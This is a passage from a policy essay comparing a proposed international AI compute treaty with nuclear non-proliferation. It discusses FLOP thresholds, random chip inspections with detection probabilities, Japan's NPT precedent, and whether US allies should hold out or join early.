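Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any run longer than about 34 minutes would need approval, and the laboratory would reach the banned level after 2.3 days. The sixty-day run would use about 26 times the legal maximum. No inspection terms could make that run legal, so the ally would have to decide what would compensate it for cancelling the project. Belfield starts from 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which governments had begun to require extra scrutiny in 2024. The same laboratory would need almost eight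 months to reach it. The choice of threshold therefore matters more to the ally than any detail of inspection.

Suppose negotiators agree on inspections for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, so that the laboratory may go ahead if it admits inspectors. Belfield suggests that inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. The ally wants its laboratory to be treated the same as an American competitor with 100,000 chips. The table gives the chance of finding at least one tampered chip if each laboratory has disabled the monitoring on 100 chips and every examination is reliable.

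| Laboratory | Chips examined | Share of all chips | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, 10,000 chips | 300 | 3% | 95% |
| American, 100,000 chips | 300 | 0.3% | 26% |
| American, 100,000 chips | 3,000 | 3% | 95% |

If "equal" means the same number of examinations, the ally bears ten times its competitor's burden relative to size, and the competitor is much more likely to escape detection. Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, which supports the ally's preferred rule that inspectors should examine the same share everywhere. That rule is the reverse of the NPT's square-root formula, which favoured large plants.

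The ally could then ask for terms like those in Japan's protocol, with its own inspectors examining the chips while international staff observe, and the training code and data staying in the building. It could also insist that American laboratories admit inspectors on the same day as its own, since Japan ratified four and a half years before the American safeguards agreement took effect. Between signing and ratifying, it could host a trial inspection and compare it with one at an American laboratory.

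Chip supply would be the hardest term to secure. The ally might ask Washington to license the next generation of chips before it ratified, but it would need another generation a few years later. By then it would already have let inspectors into its data centre, and it would have less to offer in return.

### Where the comparison fails

In the 1970s the US government itself enriched Japan's uranium, whereas private companies now sell AI chips and models. Governments can stop a company from exporting more easily than they can make it sell. Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that governments could supervise the few companies involved. Belfield counts one to three companies at many stages of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment. Having so few companies makes export bans easier to enforce, but it does not help an ally that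 wants guaranteed delivery.

A country can return uranium or put it under seal, but once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, copies can spread without limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Defenders of the analogy would control training, before a dangerous model exists. Belfield points out that a frontier training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power, which would be difficult to hide. In 2023 Mauricio Baker concluded from the history of nuclear inspections that the problems of verifying AI hardware could become manageable if governments prepared in advance.

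That reply weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, below even the threshold for their proposed ban. They would therefore also restrict research, but that has far less support than inspecting data centres.

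AI has no agreed inspection body, whereas the IAEA was already thirteen years old when the NPT came into force. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as the strongest precedents for such a body. Belfield would build one gradually from the existing testing institutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that treaties are hard to enforce when powers are in conflict, that AI develops faster than diplomacy, and that industry might capture the regulator.

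Benefits and dangers are also hard to separate. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank or its attackers. Belfield answers that a central project could offer access to a model through licensed companies while guarding the weights, much as an enrichment plant sells reactor fuel without handing over its centrifuges. Nuclear benefits and dangers were not fully separated either, as Japan's plutonium shows. But reactor fuel needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, while a user who gets around a model's safeguards may have the dangerous ability at once.

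No country offers protection against AI comparable to the nuclear umbrella. The existing alliances still cover armed attack, whatever technology an enemy uses, so Japan and South Korea would keep their main guarantee. But the alliances do not entitle an ally to a share of the leading models or to compensation if its industries fall behind.

### Holding out or joining early

Allies have a good case for bargaining before they join. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would need only a few producing countries, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Once they had set it up, other countries would want to join to keep buying chips. Producers therefore have the most influence while the agreement is still a draft. Waiting worked for Japan because the IAEA wanted Japan's large nuclear industry inside its system.

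Allies might also threaten to build a joint project without the United States. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. It would be a poor second choice, and Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could pursue it if Washington threatened to stop defending them against China. Their dependence on American protection would limit their leverage in AI negotiations even if nobody mentioned it.

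One argument against waiting is that new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive, which Belfield argues makes chips hard to stockpile. An ally that lost access to new chips for two or three years could fall far behind, whereas Japan spent six years outside the NPT without losing its nuclear fuel supply. The United States and China might also settle the main terms without the ally. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

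Delay could also lead to more intrusive inspection, which an ally would be holding out to avoid. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, after two years inspectors would have to monitor clusters of about two H100s to have the same assurance. A treaty that might cover a few national data centres if signed now could reach universities and small companies if signed later.
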